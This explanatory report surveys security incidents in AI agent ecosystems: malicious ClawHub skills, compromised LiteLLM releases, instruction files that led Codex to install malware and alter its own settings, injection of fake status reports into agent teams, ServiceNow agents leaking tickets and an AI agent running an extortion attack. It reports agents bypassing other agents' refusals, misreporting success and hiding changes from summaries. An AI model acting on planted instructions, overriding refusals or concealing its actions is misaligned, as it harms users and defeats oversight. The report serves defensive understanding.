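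In both cases a person could have checked the publisher. The name collisions the NSA describes happen later, when the orchestrator looks up a tool the model has requested. Some orchestrators search both the user's computer and public registries. If an attacker publishes a tool under the same or a similar name, the orchestrator may load the attacker's code instead of the tool the user installed. An attacker can also cause this by tampering with the orchestrator's settings to force it to fall back on another source.

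Two connected servers can also offer tools with the same name. If the meeting assistant has two tools called "send mail", a request for "send mail" doesn't specify which server should receive it. According to the NSA, many MCP clients can't give each tool a unique identifier or set strict rules for choosing between sources. A hostile server's tool can then replace a legitimate one and receive the arguments meant for it.

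Combining the server's name with the tool's name would remove the ambiguity, provided that the orchestrator also checks where each server came from. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names, which catches identical names but not similar ones. The NSA lists this problem among risks "identified and/or exploited", so its guidance doesn't show how often attackers have exploited it against real users.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

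OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

At the start of February, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, used an OpenClaw agent to do this and checked every finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

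The skills in this campaign looked professional, but their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the month to steal saved passwords, browser data, files and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a program that recorded keystrokes. Koi describes users following the installation instructions, while Unit 42 describes agents doing so. In both accounts, the skill's text was enough to deliver the attack, and conventional malware then carried out the theft.

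Many of the skills targeted people with assets worth stealing, including 111 that offered tools for cryptocurrency. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's command-line program. Of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, two contained a working search tool with a hidden backdoor that gave the attacker control of the computer during normal use. Another posed as a weather tool and stole the agent's settings file.

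Levi, a researcher also auditing the registry on 1 February, found nine malicious skills from one publisher, with about 6,880 downloads in total. As with postmark-mcp, the downloads don't show that anyone used the skills or lost data.

ClawHub first responded by letting users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. Within days, according to OpenClaw, it also began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. Verma (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* that ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scan finds safe, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns.

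### How common were they?

Several companies counted bad skills on ClawHub, with quite different results.

| Researcher | Skills examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) | Harmful behaviour, with every finding checked by a person |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious (about 7.7%) | Continued scanning as the registry grew |
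| Bitdefender, early February 2026 | Skills from the first few weeks | About 17% malicious | Malicious payloads |
| Antiy, by 5 February 2026 | ClawHub packages | 1,184 malicious | Packages linked to 12 accounts |
| Snyk, early February 2026 | 3,984 | 283 vulnerable (7.1%) | Exposure of credentials to the model |

*Unit 42 gives Bitdefender's figure, VPN Central gives Antiy's and Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) gives Snyk's.*

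Unlike the other figures, Snyk's 7.1% (283 skills) counts skills that put passwords, keys or tokens into the text that the model reads, where they could leak through a later prompt injection or by accident in a reply. An honest author can make that mistake, so Snyk's figure can't meaningfully be added to a percentage of malicious skills.

Counts of malicious skills also differ. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages on 5 February, while Koi had found 824 malicious skills 11 days later. One account had published 677 of Antiy's packages, so the total depends heavily on how researchers count hundreds of nearly identical uploads from one publisher. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the malicious share of the registry fell because the registry grew even faster.

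The counts show that publishing malicious skills in bulk was easy and that ClawHub's checks in January 2026 were inadequate. These percentages don't measure a typical user's chance of installing something harmful, because one popular malicious skill can affect more people than hundreds of copies that nobody downloads.

### Skills that scanning missed

Unit 42 returned to ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the scanning had begun, and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two used false installation requirements to lead users to Mac malware, much as ClawHavoc had. A third used a file so large that many scanners would not process it. The software company JFrog had publicly identified that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean verdict from VirusTotal.

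The other two skills made money through the instructions they gave the agent. One offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, it told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in it. The user received what looked like independent advice. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list, without updating the skill.

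The fifth skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator would then buy a new token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this financial fraud but doesn't report how many users took part or how much they lost.

The product comparison skill shows the limits of malware scanning most clearly. Referral links are legal and common, and the agent used its tools as intended, so a scanner looking for harmful code would have found nothing. Classifying the skill as malicious required judging whether it misled users. Unit 42 also notes that the publisher's domain had a history of malicious use. A skill with the same instructions and a clean domain would be harder to classify.

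Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Five examples can't show how many others the scanning missed or how many attacks it stopped.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

Checking the publisher's name doesn't help when attackers get into the publisher's release process. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets applications reach models from many companies through one interface. Companies that run the gateway store their model access keys in it, so a compromised copy can let attackers steal those keys.

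On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. The code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to Schaumann's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a copy of LiteLLM's notice hosted by the university METU, traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. The security company Integrity360 says the attackers published the first version with a stolen PyPI token.

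Integrity360 credits FutureSearch with the discovery. The second version ran whenever a Python program started, and a mistake in the malware made it launch copies of itself until FutureSearch's computer crashed. The crash confirms that at least one user ran the malware. When the malware became public knowledge, the attackers flooded the GitHub discussion with spam and used compromised accounts to close it.

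Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and that PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted them by 16:00. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first version appeared. Both accounts could be right if PyPI acted before FutureSearch had worked out what was wrong. The 40-minute figure doesn't establish how many people downloaded the malware.

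Customers using LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the program and the software it needs) avoided the problem because the image specified an exact version of each component. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, and published a clean version on 30 March.

On 21 October, the company's release process built, signed and published another malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a master key that had been in a public repository since May and led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the release.

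This time, LiteLLM's Docker images were malicious as well as its PyPI package. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and the images were available for about an hour longer. The malware collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model companies' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) gives a similar account of what it stole. LiteLLM withdrew the release and said its private enterprise version was unaffected.

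A user who checked the October package's signature would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it. Waiting a few days before installing a new version would have avoided both attacks, but would also delay urgent security fixes.

### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read instructions that don't come from a registry. Developers often put a text file in a project's folder to tell an agent how to work on it, and Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read such files automatically.

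On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a real attack on a customer's computer. Forever found a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder. Codex had followed it and tried to install a known malicious npm package designed for theft, but Forever's software blocked the package before any of its code ran.

The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then showed that a website could save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking the visitor. Operating systems require approval before running a program from the internet, but that protection doesn't cover text files. Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer, so a website download is only a possible explanation.

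In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed its own settings during the attack, which affected later sessions in other folders. Claude Code was much harder to fool, but a different file got it to expose the user's login token about half the time.

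The danger depends on where people start their agents. Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers are companies, so the share among all users may differ.

In an earlier NVIDIA demonstration, a malicious code library added a file instructing Codex to slow down the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the ordinary danger of a compromised library. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, since the attacker's code was already running on the computer and could have changed the program directly. It doesn't cover Forever's case, where the attacker starts with only a text file and needs the agent to turn it into running code.

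Google Cloud describes a code editor settings file, hidden in what looked like a programming exercise, that could cause an outside program to run when someone opened the project. This could happen without an agent following any instructions. Security software failed to detect the file for several days, and Google linked it to an attacker the company was already tracking.

An agent could be designed to ignore instruction files in Downloads, or to require approval from outside the model before changing its own settings. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents were designed to follow these files, but this excuses a design that could be safer. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the kind of change used in Forever's test. The user can therefore refuse it if they recognise what they are approving.

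## 2025 and 2026: agents that call other agents

A mail tool only sends the message it receives. If the meeting assistant hands a job to another agent instead, a second model reads the request, works out how to do it and calls tools of its own. Developers divide work this way because an agent with a narrow job and a few suitable tools may do that job better than one agent that does everything. But the messages between the two agents may leave out who requested the job and which tools the second agent used.

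### How one agent finds another

The simplest arrangement is a fixed team of agents that the developer chooses in advance, for example one that browses the web, one that reads files, one that writes code and one that runs it. In some systems the agents take turns in a set order. In others, a coordinator agent has information about every member and selects which one acts next based on what the others have reported.

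Some company platforms keep an internal directory of agents instead. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes one in which a program looks up an agent's address and then calls it. The two steps require separate permissions, so an administrator can let a program see that an agent exists without letting the program call it.

Agents from different companies need a shared format. Google released one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the foundation's website, reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. But Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched for agent cards, the protocol's public descriptions of agents,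 and found that most did not follow the standard.

This description, called an agent card, is a short file that lists the agent's name, abilities and address, and how callers must identify themselves. Another agent can get the card from a standard location on the owner's website, from a registry, or from its own settings if a developer has put it there. It then sends the chosen agent a message. Unless the answer is quick, the chosen agent returns a task with an ID, which the caller can use to follow the work until it finishes, fails or needs further input.

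An MCP server gives callers its tool definitions, but an A2A agent doesn't expose its tools, memory, model or plans. This protects its owner's business but prevents the caller from checking for Willison's lethal trifecta. For example, a travel-booking agent might have a mail tool, a browser and a customer database, and its agent card doesn't have to mention any of them.

The card's text also enters the calling model's context, as a tool description does, and the caller uses it to decide where to send work. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare relays Palo Alto Networks' warnings that an attacker can hide instructions in a card's descriptions, or copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, so the caller can detect any later change. A valid signature doesn't show that the signer should be trusted with the work,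 and there is no standard registry where the caller could check this.

Cards can also help attackers by disclosing information. The A2A Project warns that a card may reveal the address of an internal agent or describe a sensitive ability, and recommends access controls for such cards. An agent that accepts requests from unknown callers still needs a card they can read, so the protocol allows a second, fuller card for callers who have identified themselves.

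### Whose authority reaches the last agent?

Suppose the user asks the meeting assistant to order lunch for the budget meeting. The assistant passes the order to the company's facilities agent, which sends it to a caterer's agent along with its own credential. The credential proves that the facilities agent sent the order, but not whether the order for 40 people came from an employee or from a stranger's note in the calendar.

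If each agent acts with its own permissions, a junior employee can get the facilities agent to do things the employee isn't allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's update agent, which cleared the firewall's logs for an insider, had this problem. If every agent instead acts with the permissions of whoever started the task, those permissions become available to anyone whose text gets into the task. A stranger's calendar note is then more dangerous when the finance director asks an agent about the meeting than when a trainee does.

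The agents could pass the user's credentials down the chain, but Ghumare warns that every agent along the way could read them. A2A lets an agent pause its task and ask for authorisation. If its caller is also working for someone else, the caller can pause too and pass the request up. The credential should then go to the agent that needs it by a separate route. Under the protocol, pausing doesn't authorise anything, and an agent can't assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages.

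This can bring a person back into the decision, but that person may be reading an explanation written by an agent several steps away. The user in the WhatsApp demonstration had a similar difficulty with a single agent. Reconstructing events afterwards is also hard because each layer of agents and tool servers keeps separate records.

### Tests on teams of agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a fixed team of agents protects its user from hostile content. All the agents were benign, and the attacker controlled only a web page or a file that the team read. An attack counted as successful if the team tried to run a program that would give the attacker control of the computer. The researchers had altered the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop.

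The experiments used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with settings as close to the defaults as possible. They covered three of AutoGen's several ways to coordinate a team of agents: a coordinator called Selector, a more elaborate one called Magentic-One that also keeps a record of the task's progress, and a fixed order of turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash.

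Agents in a team exchange both the content they were asked for and reports on how the work is going, including error messages. A coordinator relies on the reports to choose the next step. Triedman and colleagues wrote hostile content that looked like one of these reports. The agent that read it passed it on, and the coordinator treated it as that agent's own report of a problem and assigned the next step accordingly. The researchers describe the reading agent as a confused deputy, because the attacker's request reached the coordinator as the output of a trusted agent.

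| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

*How often a malicious web page led the team to try to run the attacker's program, in the tests by Triedman and colleagues.*

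The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five systems, mostly lower than a plain average of the rates above. Success depended on the route as well as the model. On MetaGPT, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on average when it came from a web page, but only 3% when it came from a file already on the computer. On Crew AI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data, which took more steps and succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and the route.

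When the researchers openly asked teams of GPT-4o agents to run a malicious program, the teams refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When an attack with the same goal came through a web page, they tried to run the program in 58% to 90% of trials.

Some agents recognized the danger, but the malicious code was run anyway. In one AutoGen run, the agent that wrote code refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, labelled it dangerous and not to be executed, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code. Another AutoGen team described a harmless file, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' malicious files and ran it.

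Three older prompt injection texts, written with a single agent in mind, almost never worked on these systems. Text aimed at a team's internal reports worked much better, so a team that passes the older tests may still be unsafe. Triedman and colleagues conclude that theirs is a different kind of attack. That seems too strong, because text in a web page still made a model do what an attacker wanted, which is what indirect prompt injection has meant since 2023.

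The researchers didn't test the same content on a single agent with all the same tools. Their results therefore show that extra agents often failed to protect the user, but not that adding them made matters worse. The models they tested are also old. Some 2026 models resist known attacks far better, so these percentages don't apply to them. A model that refuses more often would help, as long as the other agents can't work around its refusals.

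### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described how one Now Assist agent could call another on an attacker's behalf.

Three defaults made this possible. The available models supported discovery between agents, the platform put agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and it made each newly published agent visible to its teammates. When an agent couldn't finish a job alone, the platform searched the team for a more suitable agent and passed the job to it. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators didn't know the components doing this existed.

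Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets (reports of IT problems), and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also set up an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's. That user opened a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the second agent copied a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

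Other tests gave an attacker's account administrator rights and, where the system could send email, mailed records to an outsider.

In the ticket attack, both agents had the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the task unless a customer changes the setting. The second agent just had more tools, and the only party with low privileges was the person who wrote the ticket. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which isn't quite accurate for this case.

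ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that this was the expected result of certain default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI".

ServiceNow's reply is accurate about agent discovery: the company designed agents to find each other, and customers can switch that off. But it is a poor answer to the leak, because ServiceNow's access rules barred the ordinary user from reading the confidential ticket and the agents disclosed it anyway. An administrator who had set those rules correctly would have had no reason to expect this unless they also knew that the platform had automatically grouped agents into teams. Clearer documentation helps administrators who read it. Keeping new agents hidden until someone chose to share them would also protect those who don't, but customers would have to do more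 work before their agents could cooperate.

The default settings alone weren't enough for these attacks to work. According to AppOmni, the attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without supervision, and a setting that forces supervised tools to run unattended is off by default. If a customer required approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, the administrator would have a chance to notice that an agent sorting one ticket was trying to edit another.

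Costello gave no success rate and reported no real victims. AppOmni launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that month (AppOmni, 2025), so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But customers don't need to buy anything to follow its advice on supervising agents and splitting them into separate teams.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. Binance said in an incident report on 3 November that one of its internal AI tools had played a part in the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

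| Date | What the attackers did | Reported use of the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool | None |
| September | Approached a second engineer with a fake job and infected his computer through a coding test | None |
| 20 October | Took control of the systems of two wallet developers | Used together with the infected computer |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers | None |

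Binance had detected the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. On 29 October they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

According to the article's opening sentence, the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. In the detailed sequence of events, they used it only to reach the two developers' systems, nine days before they took control of the wallets. The public account establishes that they used the tool for that earlier step, but not that they needed it.

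Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that this step was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other elements were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and that "none of it required a model". Segal adds that security experts have long asked what attackers could do with their own AI, but much less often what they could do with a victim's.

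The published sequence and what happened to the money both support this. Greig reports that Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought the rapid laundering was probably ordinary automation under human supervision rather than the work of an AI agent. Segal also claims that this is the first large incident to raise the question publicly, but that depends on what counts as large.

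Neither Constantin's article nor Segal's account explains how the attackers controlled the tool, which matters more for defence. They may have planted text that misled a model. Or they may have given the tool orders from the infected engineer's account, in which case it obeyed what looked like an authorised employee, and training the model to resist injection would not have helped. Binance's chief executive said that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces, so the full explanation may never be known. The theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder move between employees' systems, but the facts known so far don't show whether one agent deceived another.

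Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and revoked credentials linked to the affected engineers. These steps address the stolen access, but limiting what the AI tool could reach from any one employee's account would be a separate fix.

### When a second agent is a check

In Triedman's tests and at ServiceNow, the extra agent mostly gave attackers another route. It could have acted as a check if it had been given the user's original request and if its refusal had been final.

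Some of the coding agents in Triedman's tests correctly refused on safety grounds but couldn't stop the orchestrator from looking for another way to complete the task. Trying another way is useful when a file is missing but dangerous after a safety refusal, and the systems tested didn't reliably distinguish between the two. The orchestrator could stop the task and ask the user whenever an agent refuses on safety grounds. Mistaken refusals would then interrupt legitimate work, but that is probably worth accepting when the agents can run code.

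ServiceNow's record-changing agent had less evidence that anything was wrong, because it received a job that it had the tools to do, under an administrator's permissions. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools that the agents used, and a separate model could do that before each call goes ahead. That model would need the administrator's request and the proposed call, but preferably not the ticket's text, because an attacker could include instructions for the checking model there too.

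Dividing tools among agents can also protect a user without relying on any agent's judgment, as long as the agent that reads strangers' text can't call the one with dangerous tools. Ten agents that can all find each other have 10 × 9 = 90 possible direct handovers, while two separate teams of five have 2 × 5 × 4 = 40. Which agents share a team matters more than the number of possible handovers. Putting ServiceNow's ticket reader and record editor in different teams would have blocked Costello's attack, but the attack would still have been possible in a team containing only those two agents.

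## 2026: attacks on orchestration servers and flaws found in tools

The attacks on teams of agents worked only if at least one agent acted on text from an outsider. An attacker who takes over the server that runs the orchestrator does not need this, because the server holds the agents' credentials and can call their tools directly. In 2026 attackers repeatedly targeted these servers, especially those running Langflow. Researchers also found hundreds of flaws in the tools that orchestrators call.

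### What an orchestration server holds

Suppose the meeting assistant's developer had built it with Langflow, an open-source platform for making agents. The developer connects boxes on a screen, one each for the model, the calendar and mail, and Langflow runs the result, called a flow, on a server. The server needs the calendar and mail tokens and a key for the model provider's service. If colleagues build flows on the same server, it holds their credentials too. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, says Langflow servers hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database connections.

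Langflow also runs code by design. Users can write their own components in Python, which the server must be able to run. An attacker therefore only needs to get access to this feature, whereas on most websites they would need a flaw that lets them run code.

Many of these servers are on the internet so that colleagues or customers can use the flows. Clark (2026) says in *JADEPUFFER* that teams often set them up quickly and without network controls. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, says much the same about experimental AI servers, and that their computing power and bandwidth are useful to criminals. Attackers can use even a server with no credentials on it to mine cryptocurrency or help flood a website with traffic.

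VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, put real but deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers online to see what attackers would do. The first attacker it describes wanted credentials and, over two weeks, installed a program to collect them, software for relaying traffic, and a remote-control tool.

### Eighteen months of Langflow flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. On 30 October 2026 the catalogue listed six flaws in Langflow, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). An attacker could exploit each of the flaws below without an account, although exploiting some depended on the server's settings.

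| Flaw | Made public | What was wrong | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 2025 | A code checker ran strangers' code | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | January 2026 | Langflow ran unchecked text as Python | Over 360 attempts on VulnCheck's decoys |
| CVE-2026-33017 | March 2026 | A feature for public flows ran visitors' code | In CISA's catalogue since 25 March 2026 |
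| CVE-2026-9198 | July 2026 | Automatic login gave strangers access to the code checker | In CISA's catalogue since 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-19286 | August 2026 | Public Agent2Agent access let callers run code | Not in CISA's catalogue on 30 October |
| CVE-2026-93680 | October 2026 | Callers could bypass authentication | Not in CISA's catalogue on 30 October |
| CVE-2026-110186 | October 2026 | Callers could run code | Not in CISA's catalogue on 30 October |

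The first flaw was in a Langflow feature that checked whether a user's Python was valid. The feature ran the code to check it, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) explains that it accepted requests from people who hadn't logged in. Langflow fixed this in version 1.3.0. Paganini's *News Flodrix botnet targets vulnerable Langflow servers* (2025) reports that attackers were using the flaw in June 2025 to install Flodrix, which adds a computer to a network of hijacked machines.

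Attackers were still exploiting unpatched servers a year later. In July 2026 Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, described an extortion attack that began with the same flaw. An AI agent, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, searched the Langflow server for model providers' keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database and tried default passwords on neighbouring systems. It then attacked a separate production server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. The agent never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records.

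Clark's evidence that a model ran the operation includes the agent's speed (it diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds) and the explanatory comments throughout its disposable code. Sysdig did not see where the agent got the password for the production database, so the Langflow server may have given the attacker only a base.

### Twenty hours, or seven months

Langflow lets the owner of a flow publish it for people without accounts. This feature also accepted a visitor's own version of the flow and ran any Python in it, without isolating it from the rest of the server. The advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

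No exploit was public at that point. Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which identified the affected feature and explained the fault. It recorded attacks from six addresses in 48 hours. Four of them sent identical probes and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. One attacker took passwords and keys from a decoy just under 25 hours after the advisory.

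For *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), SC Media asked Sysdig whether these visitors could have been security researchers. Clark answered that researchers don't normally download further malicious programs onto a machine, as one visitor had tried to do. That is a good answer for the later visitors, but those from the first four addresses only tested for the flaw.

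Sysdig observed attacks on decoys, so its observations are evidence of how quickly attackers acted and what they wanted, but not of how many companies lost data. CISA's listing eight days later is better evidence that attacks had spread. Sysdig says organisations typically take about 20 days to install a fix, which would leave most of them vulnerable for nearly three weeks after the first attacks.

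Attackers took much longer to exploit CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in older versions of Langflow that gives an attacker full administrator rights on the server. Researchers at Trend Micro reported it in July 2025 through a disclosure programme, which made it public in January 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. VulnCheck first saw it exploited only around the end of August. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers then made more than 360 attempts on VulnCheck's decoys in the UK, looking for stored keys and ways to log in remotely.

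In August, attackers also tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow that let outsiders read any file Langflow could open. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 addresses trying to use it between 19 and 31 August. The exposed files included the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone holding that key could forge tokens even after the owner had installed the fix, so CrowdSec told owners to replace the key as well.

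### Automatic login

The flaw that CISA added in August, CVE-2026-9198, again involved the code checker of 2025. Langflow had put the checker behind a login, but an automatic login feature, on by default, gave administrator access to anyone who could reach the server. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes how an outsider could use the two together to run code on a default installation. MITRE is the US non-profit that runs the CVE list. CSA Singapore also warned, in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, that attackers were using the flaw.

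Automatic login is convenient for someone trying Langflow on their own laptop, where a password adds little, but the same default applied when they moved the program to a public server. A comment in the code warned that the setting "should only be used in development environments", though the person who installed the program might never read it.

On 24 August IBM, which handles Langflow's security reports, announced three more flaws that allowed users to run code on a server. One was in Langflow's support for the Agent2Agent protocol. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) explains that a restriction meant to stop callers from running code did not work properly. An outsider could exploit this only if the owner had switched on Agent2Agent and published a flow that required no login. The other two flaws required an account. One of them let a user bypass a setting that administrators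 might use to disable custom components because those components run code.

IBM's next large bulletin, on 28 October, covered four flaws in Langflow itself. IBM rated two of them 9.8 out of 10 for severity, one that let attackers bypass authentication and one that let them run code. They affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to IBM, one of the four flaws let an outsider run code through the request for a list of MCP tools, which is normally the harmless first step in using a server. Another was an incomplete fix to automatic login.

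A third flaw, with a score of 8.8, affected Langflow's built-in assistant. A user with few privileges could make the assistant write or submit a component that ran commands on the server. This attack relied partly on the model's ability to write code, whereas an attacker could exploit most of the earlier flaws by contacting Langflow's software directly.

Only version 1.13.0 fixed the October flaws, and it also turned off automatic login by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had all of them. No attacks using these flaws were known when Cornelißen (2026) wrote about them in *Langflow* on 3 November. He still advised owners of servers that had been open to the internet to replace every stored key, since updating doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already copied.

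### LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain and its companion library LangGraph, which is for agents that keep track of long tasks, usually run inside a developer's own application, so an outsider can reach them only by sending data that the application will pass on. The maths chain of 2023 ran whatever program the model wrote, but the parts that failed in 2025 and 2026 were meant to save, search for and load data, not to run code.

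The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in how LangChain saves objects such as chat messages as text and rebuilds them later. LangChain labels its own objects so that it can identify them. In December 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed that LangChain failed to neutralise the same label in data from outside. LangChain could therefore load that data as one of its own objects and fill in secrets from the application's settings.

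The outside data could include extra fields in a model's reply, so an attacker might use prompt injection to get the data into the application and then exploit the old flaw. LangChain's fix limited which objects the framework would rebuild and stopped it from reading secrets by default. These changes protect an application even if its model still follows the attacker's instructions.

LangGraph had a similar problem with checkpoints, the saved states from which an agent can resume its work. In CVE-2025-64439, an older method of reading checkpoints could run an attacker's code while rebuilding an object. The attacker first had to get malicious data into a checkpoint, which is easier in an application that saves users' text than in one that stores only its own records.

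CVE-2025-67644 was an SQL injection flaw in the LangGraph component that stores checkpoints in an SQLite database. The component inserted search filter names into database commands without checking them. If an application let users supply those names, they could read other people's checkpoints. A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-34070, affected older LangChain functions for loading prompt templates. These functions accepted file paths outside the intended folder, so an application that took its template settings from users could disclose other files on the server.

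All four flaws depended on how a developer had used the library, so a severity score is hard to apply to any particular application. An application that never loads outside data through the affected functions is at little risk. But its developers may not know whether it loads data this way, because LangChain calls some of these functions internally.

### Programs that start MCP servers

An MCP client starts a server on the user's own computer by running a command from the application's settings, much as if the user had typed it. Two disputes about safety in 2025 and 2026 concerned who could supply that command.

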